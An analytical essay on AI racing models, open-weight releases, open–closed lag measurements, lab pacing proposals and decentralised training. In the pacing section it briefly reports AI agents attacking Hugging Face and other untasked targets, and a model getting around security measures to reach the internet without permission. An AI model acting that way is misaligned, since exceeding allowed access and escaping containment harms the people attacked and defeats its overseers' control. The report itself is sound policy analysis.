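Developers who compete have a further reason to take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

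A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also makes disaster more likely in the cases it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

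s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Knowledge of the contest usually makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble on low safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at how close the runner-up is and drops its precautions if the gap is small. With μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

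| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When the importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

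These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has only one finish line, one possible disaster and no regulators, and the teams can't strike a deal. The model is still useful for working out which effects of openness to examine. Openness could add competitors and reveal how close they are, but it could also reduce enmity if losers expect to share the benefits.

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and research ideas promptly, which gives rivals more help than weights alone would. Developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them would be closer, and the leader might be unable to pause. If making a nearly finished system safe took six more months, a careful team that took the time might lose its lead to a careless one. The same might happen if a safety measure made the AI run a hundred times slower.

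He also gives several reasons to favour openness. It makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. It lets outsiders help with safety work, where a developer's staff may fool themselves more easily than they do about performance because they get less clear feedback. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than people whose company is trying to win. If developers commit to openness early, in a way that is hard to reverse, each has less to fear from losing. This reduces the enmity between them, which lowers the risk in the racing model.

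A developer could make that commitment, publish early while little is at stake, and stop publishing as its models become dangerous, but rivals who foresee this have no reason to trust its promise to share. On balance, Bostrom thinks that losing the option to slow down is a strong reason against openness about code and science near the end of a race. He is much more favourable to openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which a closed lab could share without publishing its weights.

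### Attack and defence

An open release equips both sides, so its effect depends on how the balance between them shifts as both grow stronger. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this for software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to have

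A × (1 − D/N)

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws in the system, if each side finds 10, the attacker keeps 9. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds them all, none are left. More searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The same happens when an army guards a border. A wall along half of it mostly shows the invader where to go, while a wall along all of it is far more than twice as useful.

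The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that relaxing the first assumption would favour the defender, who can repair any flaw that both sides find. This is a point in favour of a shared open model, since attackers and defenders who use the same tool will probably find many of the same flaws. New flaws help the attacker, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

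The model also counts every flaw the defender finds as closed. In practice, a hospital may take months to install a repair that a software company has published. Suppose that defenders close only half of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. When each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker then keeps about 50 instead of 9, and when each finds all 100, the attacker keeps 50 instead of none. If defenders close half or fewer of the flaws they find, improving the search tools never reaches the point where it favours defence. A better open AI model could therefore make a well-run cloud service safer and an old hospital network more vulnerable.

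Garfinkel and Dafoe mention biological weapons only as a question for later work, but their reasoning suggests why defence might not catch up with them. Defence catches up when the number of weak points is limited and the defender can cover them. A defender can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design, and can't fix people's vulnerabilities with an update as it could with software. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly, as an example of a slow defence.

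Some biological defences work against many pathogens at once. Tse and colleagues recommend mandatory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and better ventilation would slow many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has thought of. Such measures could eventually protect against pathogens as thorough patching protects software. But publishing a model that can design pathogens wouldn't put these measures in place, and they can't help until they are.

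### Marginal risk and the value of waiting

A decision about one particular model needs an estimate of its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for making one:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
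4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its steps for assessing risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. It also worked through two cases. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. It judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

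The conclusion about hacking dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test of exploiting real security flaws, which casts doubt on that assumption.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones can mislead if developers repeat the exercise at every release, even when each comparison is sound. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, warns that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any single release being a clear leap. For example, if ten successive releases each raised the risk by a hypothetical 7%, each increase would look minor, but together they would nearly double the risk. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative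 trend as well as each release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or the cost of withholding it. A simple sum can add these. Suppose a developer holds back a model that another developer will match with an open one after some months, the open–closed lag. The value of holding it back is then

(monthly harm avoided × months of lag) − harm that defenders would have prevented with the open model in those months

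Keeping a model closed avoids only the extra harm that publishing it would cause, because people can misuse or steal a closed model too.

The numbers in this example are invented. If publishing would add 10 units of harm a month and the lag is three months, holding back avoids 30 units. If defenders would have used the open model to prevent 4 units a month, holding back also gives up 12 units of prevention, for a net benefit of 18. With a twelve-month lag, the net benefit would be 72. If defenders would instead have prevented 13 units a month, holding back for three months causes 9 units of net harm. The harm avoided and the prevention given up both grow in proportion to the lag, so in this simple version a longer lag widens the gap between the two choices without changing which is better.

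The answer depends on who the developer lets use the closed model. If vetted defenders could use it to prevent 10 of those 13 units, holding back would give up only 3 units a month, and a three-month delay would bring a net benefit of 21. This requires the lab to choose the right defenders before they need help, which didn't happen for Hugging Face in July 2026.

The benefit of the delay also depends on how people use it. If they repair software or set up DNA checks in that time, some of the benefit lasts after an equivalent open model appears. Otherwise, the same attacks may come three months later.

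### Abuse by a few holders

So far the sum counts only misuse by people who download the model. The N-holder formula also applies to a few companies or governments that keep a powerful model to themselves, since they could abuse it too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five organisations hold the capability and each has a 1% chance of using it to seize lasting power. The chance that at least one does is about 5%, roughly half the 10% risk from 100,000 holders with a one-in-a-million chance each. But if a seizure of power would do ten times as much damage as an attack by a lone user, the expected harm from the five is about five times as great.

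Expected harm from concentration counts against holding back the weights only to the extent that publishing them would reduce it. Suppose such an abuse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each month and would do 100,000 units of damage. The expected harm is then 10 units a month. If publishing the weights removed the danger entirely, all 10 units would count against holding them back, but if it removed a tenth of the danger, only 1 unit would. All the numbers in the table are invented. They are in units of harm per month except in the last column, where a positive figure favours holding back.

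| Case | Harm added by publishing | Harm defenders would prevent | Concentration harm that publishing would remove | Net value of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, with slow defence | 10 | 1 | 1 | +24 |
| Software, with fast repairs | 10 | 13 | 1 | −12 |
| Software, with fast repairs and closed access for vetted defenders | 10 | 3 | 1 | +18 |
| Software, with slow repairs; publishing ends the concentration danger | 10 | 4 | 10 | −12 |
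| Software, with slow repairs; publishing barely reduces that danger | 10 | 4 | 1 | +15 |

The concentration column is the least certain. If the monthly chance of abuse were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the 10 units would shrink to 0.1, and nobody has a good way to tell which probability is closer to the truth. Estimates for an engineered pandemic have much the same problem, because they multiply a small, unknown chance by enormous damage. Anyone who lets one of these estimates dominate the total should be willing to give the other equal consideration.

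The danger from concentration is also unlikely to grow in proportion to the lag. A company two months ahead, which is about how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the closed frontier, may not have time to turn its lead into lasting power, while a two-year lead might be decisive. Publishing the weights would end the lead only if the lead came from the model rather than the company's data centres.

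## Measurements of the race and whether it could be halted

Several groups have measured how long a closed lab's lead over open-weight developers lasts. Their estimates range from two months to ten, mostly because they measure different things. The length of the lead matters to the claim that nobody can halt the race, because it limits how long one lab could slow down alone before open-weight developers caught up.

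### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day in the period, the researchers found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The day's lag is the time since that date.

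Averaging the lag by day matters because the lag grows between releases, so a developer that quotes it at launch gives its lowest value. If an open model comes out two months behind the leader and its successor takes another four months, the lag is two months on release day, nearly six just before the successor arrives, and about four on average.

Epoch's estimate of the average lag is also shorter because it counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is "not significantly better". The scores carry error ranges of several points, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and the open model has to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 from August 2025, which scored 150.0, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, which scored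 153.5. If the open model's own score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may still be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models. The weaker private results are plausibly due to open developers tuning harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

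Mozilla measured the gap by task length instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's average gap, however, grew from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months in 2026. Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction, and neither result is firm enough to show whether the gap is closing.

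An open model can also trail by only a few months and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by June scored 60. Another forum analysis, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, found that replacing this index with the ECI gives a noticeably different curve. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

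| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla, METR task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
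| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | November 2026 | About 2 months |

Mozilla put the ECI gap at five points on 1 September, compared with Epoch's average of eight for early 2026, and Raschka's estimate of two months is lower than any earlier one. Both of these latest figures for general ability came soon after major open releases, when the lag is smallest, so four months remains a reasonable working figure.

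### What makes the race hard to stop

With a lag that short, a halt would have to include both the leaders and the followers, which are in several countries. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the release of Kimi K3 in July to argue against making American labs seek an approval that Chinese labs wouldn't need, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, so its performance wasn't a lucky jump.

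If a government stopped new sales of AI chips, the chips already in place would keep working for years. By January 2026 the global stock was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023 but on a much larger base. It also estimates that Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, roughly an eighth of the January stock.

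Followers also learn directly from leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. This requires only an account with that company's service. In July, Amodei asked for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026). According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the US government wanted to use trade and sanctions tools against conduct involving fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, not against open weights as such. Keeping weights closed therefore doesn't prevent distillation. But a follower that depends on distillation can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so a pause by the leaders would probably slow it too.

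A lab that slows down may also lose customers. Companies were switching from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present contest for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he doesn't think it is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

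### Where a brake could work

AI chips are numerous, but making them depends on a few scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala*, a page of that researcher's work, traces how a shortage of advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) held back production in late 2024, followed by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory through 2025. Few companies can supply either. Use of the chips is also concentrated enough that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers in its estimates of the largest users.

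Whether a limit on large sites would work depends on what it is supposed to stop. Epoch estimates how many calculations developers used to train particular models. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch marks this as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than an eightieth as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on the ECI, at 148.2 against 147.4. Moonshot, a follower, had matched Grok 4 in about six months with a small fraction of the computing power, presumably through better methods and perhaps through distillation.

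A rough calculation shows how much harder a small training run would be for an inspector to find than a large one. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training and the run lasts 90 days, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 chips and one the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about 1,900. The larger run draws more than 100 megawatts and the smaller one just over 1 megawatt, at the average power per chip that The Decoder's figures imply. The larger run needs a site that would be hard to hide, while many ordinary data centres could host the smaller one. If developers learn to train large models across the internet, even the larger run may not need a big site.

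These figures leave out the experiments before the final run, which can also use a lot of computing power. They still suggest that an agreement among the owners of the largest sites could slow progress at the frontier, but would do much less to stop other developers from reaching today's frontier. Such an agreement therefore offers more to people who fear the next generation of models than to people who already fear the present one.

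### Calls for pacing, and what the labs have done

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July 2026, asks for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Many opponents ignored this distinction, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the day of publication. The signatories were few but senior, and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

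Pressure for more immediate action grew in September. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the legislature's website (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs should slow down now. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack.

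His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

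Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw the essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf did not oppose slower development, but objected that the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described a total market worth $30 trillion to investors.

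On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposed a law to slow development, which would, among other things, make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version of this wait. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January 2027.

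In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of concerns about hacking. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission.

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimated that such a delay would gain a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait gains more time in his model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly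 all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, these delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

Lifland's figures are central estimates from wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody has observed for long. The comparison between them is more trustworthy than the figures, because delaying one training run lets most of a lab's research continue, whereas a waiting period holds up the feedback from each model to the next.

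Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland expects to need many years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so even his own estimate of the time needed is about as long as the lead or longer. He hopes to hold China back with export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to matter probably needs China's agreement.

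### What a halt, a slowdown and a unilateral pause would need

Amodei can call a pause infeasible and delay his own model in the same essay because a pause would require every capable developer to stop training stronger models until some agreed condition holds. Such a halt is the hardest measure to verify, since a developer could take the lead with one hidden training run. Inspectors would need to know where nearly all advanced chips are, in China as well as the United States, and have a way to check what they are used for. They would also have to decide what counts as a stronger model as better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train one.

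In a slowdown, developers keep working, but at a limited speed. Counting chips can't verify every kind of slowdown, because outsiders can't see, for example, whether a lab waited three days or ninety before letting a new model help with research. Amodei would rely on the embedded evaluators to check this. They would come from organisations such as METR and have access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs devote to AI research than block models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. A cap would probably be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but still have no reliable way to measure risk.

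Some proposals would stop development only under certain conditions. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities and a failed test triggers a pause. Developers would need to agree on the tests in advance, and the scheme could work only as well as those tests detect dangerous abilities.

A lab can pause immediately without anyone's agreement, but its rivals and the public would need to verify the pause to trust it or follow it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one model and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the pause was real if they saw the original training schedule, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

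A lasting halt or slowdown would depend above all on an agreement between the United States and China. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the staff letter and thinks those two countries would be enough to begin with. The White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After talks with Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline would let either government warn the other about an accident, but neither could use it to count the other's chips. Lifland wants the United States to pause its own AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

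In the delays of 2026, two leading labs gave up weeks of work despite heavy competition. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can slow the race, but it is weak evidence that labs would give up a year. A joint halt is untested, because nobody has yet tried the inspections it would require.

### Whether openness speeds or slows the race

Ball also argues that open weights are "inherently decelerationist". As cloudmagazin (2026) explains, he thinks open models spread capable AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the frontier, because a company that expects a free model to match its next one soon can't expect to earn back the billions it would spend. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also treats open models as the economic weak point of the frontier labs, but cautions that, although Ball personally supports open models, many of the people who shape the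 American debate have an incentive to talk down the best of them.

Spending so far gives little sign of such a brake. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), even though open models were only about three months behind closed ones for most of that time. This doesn't refute Ball, because nobody can observe what the companies would have spent without open competition, and the figure predates the release of Kimi K3.

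Some investment in AI would continue even if open models won. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that whoever runs a model, whether Kimi or Fable, has to pay for the computing behind every answer. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Cheap open models could therefore increase demand for chips while leaving frontier labs with less money for training. Ball's argument is more convincing about the labs' training budgets than about investment in AI as a whole.

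Gold wants to use this effect deliberately. His proposed law would have made Anthropic publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. He prefers this to evaluators, limits on computing power and agreements between labs because he expects the leading companies to help write such rules and then benefit from them, since only they can afford the lawyers and compliance staff. He thinks his own rule is too simple for anyone to manipulate.

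The same law would greatly help followers. A developer with the weights of the best public model could skip most of the expensive training and start improving the model, without smuggling chips or opening fraudulent accounts. The open–closed lag for public models would drop to zero on release day. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to drop its precautions, so the law could make the race more dangerous even if it reduced the leader's income. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could build on the published weights and keep their improvements private.

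A bigger difficulty is that Gold's law would exempt internal models, so it would not restrict the use of AI to build its successors. AI's growing part in that work is the main reason Amodei and the staff letter's signatories give for slowing down. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported.

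## Training runs spread across the internet

A limit on large data centres can slow AI development only while developers need them to train strong models. The start-ups Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research are trying to remove that need with decentralised training. Their runs since 2024 show roughly how far the method has come.

### Why training chips sit side by side

The most common way to split training between machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and different text to process. After each batch, every machine calculates how to change each weight. The machines average these changes and apply the result, which keeps their copies identical, before starting the next batch. Each update contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model itself.

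For a model with 10 billion weights and 32 bits per number, one update comes to 320 gigabits. Each machine has to send its share and receive the average, so about twice that amount crosses its connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, one exchange takes

(2 × 10 billion × 32 bits) ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 10,700 seconds

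or about three hours. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, took roughly 93,000 training steps, each of which would normally need an exchange.

| Connection | One exchange | 93,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Home, 60 megabits a second | 3 hours | 32 years |
| Office, 1 gigabit a second | 11 minutes | 1.9 years |
| Data centre, 3.2 terabits a second | 0.2 seconds | 5 hours |

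These times exclude the training computation. Using the same method, Epoch AI calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Besides slow links, training across the internet has to cope with machine failures. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that no machine can start the next step until all of them have finished the last one, so a single failure stalls the whole run. Even in Meta's purpose-built data centres, training the largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Volunteers' machines drop out far more often, and a conventional system would have to restart from a saved copy each time.

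### Sending less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, reduces how often the machines communicate. All participants start a round with the same model, and each trains alone on its own text for up to 500 steps. Each then sends only the change in its weights since the start of the round. The participants average these changes, use the result to update the shared model and begin the next round.

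INTELLECT-1's developers let participants train alone for 100 steps between exchanges and rounded each number in the update from 32 bits to 8, which cut the traffic 400-fold. On the home connection in the table, that would cut the time spent on exchanges from 32 years to 29 days. The participants had faster connections and trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. When all the machines were in the United States, an exchange typically took under two minutes, and the chips spent 96% of their time computing. When the machines were spread over three continents, an exchange typically took nearly eight minutes, and the chips spent 83% of their time computing.

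The saving makes training less efficient, because copies trained separately diverge and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight harms the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster to train an equally good model.

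Nous Research's DisTrO reduces the size of each message instead. It builds on an algorithm called DeMo, which still communicates at every step but sends the largest changes first and lets small ones accumulate until they are large enough to send. SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used for the run in *Covenant-72B*, combines both approaches. Participants train alone for 30 steps and then send only 64 of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position, so each block of 4,096 shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Communicating once every 30 steps raises the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. Each participant also records what it leaves out and adds it to later updates, so little is permanently lost.

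These methods require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out gaming computers once the model is large. Pluralis instead splits the model into stages. Each machine holds one stage, and every piece of text passes through a machine in each stage in turn. The machines must send each other intermediate results, about 671 megabits for one passage of text in Pluralis's run. Pluralis builds the model so that a list of coordinates one hundredth as long describes those results exactly. It also averages only 5% of the weights at a time, in the background, so nobody has to wait.

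Splitting a model this way should get easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculations in each one, which leaves more time to send the data. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no core technical barrier to volunteer training, and Epoch AI, which has no network to promote, also expects slow connections won't be what limits it. Both are extrapolating, since nobody has combined all these techniques in a frontier-size run.

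### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and the machines doing this don't have to exchange updates with each other. Each machine downloads the current weights, generates answers and sends them back as text, which is tiny compared with the weights. It can also keep working with slightly outdated weights while new ones arrive.

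Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Volunteers' computers generated solutions to maths and programming problems, and a central cluster that the company trusted used those solutions to update the weights. Sending out each new 62-gigabyte set of weights took 14 minutes on average. In earlier tests on a small model, using answers generated with weights up to four steps old did not harm training. The volunteers' computers did about 4.5 times as many calculations as the central cluster.

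INTELLECT-2's developers, however, started from an existing model, Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B, and improved on it. The run is good evidence that strangers can help improve an open model, but it depended on a large company to pay for the first and longest stage of training and publish the result.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main decentralised runs. The totals for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B use the rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Pluralis measured its own total.

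| Run | Size | Participants and hardware | Training calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 30 providers, up to 112 H100 chips, 42 days | 6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Volunteers with mixed hardware and a central cluster, two weeks | No total published |
| Consilience, on Nous Research's Psyche network (2025) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants only | 3 × 10²³ |
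| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 participants, up to 20 at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 outside machines, mostly with gaming or workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own, 40 days | 3 × 10²² |

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained in a data centre on as much text, scored 35.1%, and the 13-billion version scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1's training continued as machines joined and left, though when four of twelve dropped out at once, the developers went back to a saved copy of the model.

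The Psyche run went less well by the one comparison available. Lidin and colleagues tested a Consilience checkpoint, and it scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give. They were testing a rival's model, but they used the same procedure for all the models, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Many things besides the network could explain the result, including the training text, so it is weak evidence about DisTrO itself.

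Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likeliest continuation of a passage. But this means the best decentralised model of early 2026 roughly matched a data-centre model from 2023, almost three years older. Participants' computers spent 94.5% of their time computing, despite ordinary internet connections.

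Pluralis-8B tested whether much weaker hardware could take part. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second. For each unit of pooled computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a comparable cluster of H100s. Its training error stayed slightly above that of a centralised reference run that used the same compression, so decentralisation reduced speed more than quality.

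*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect trained the model over two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips with fast data-centre links, so it doesn't belong in the table despite its name. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from Z.ai, and published the weights and the training software. The result supports open development, but it also suggests that even a leading advocate of decentralised training preferred a central cluster for its best model.

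### The distance to the frontier

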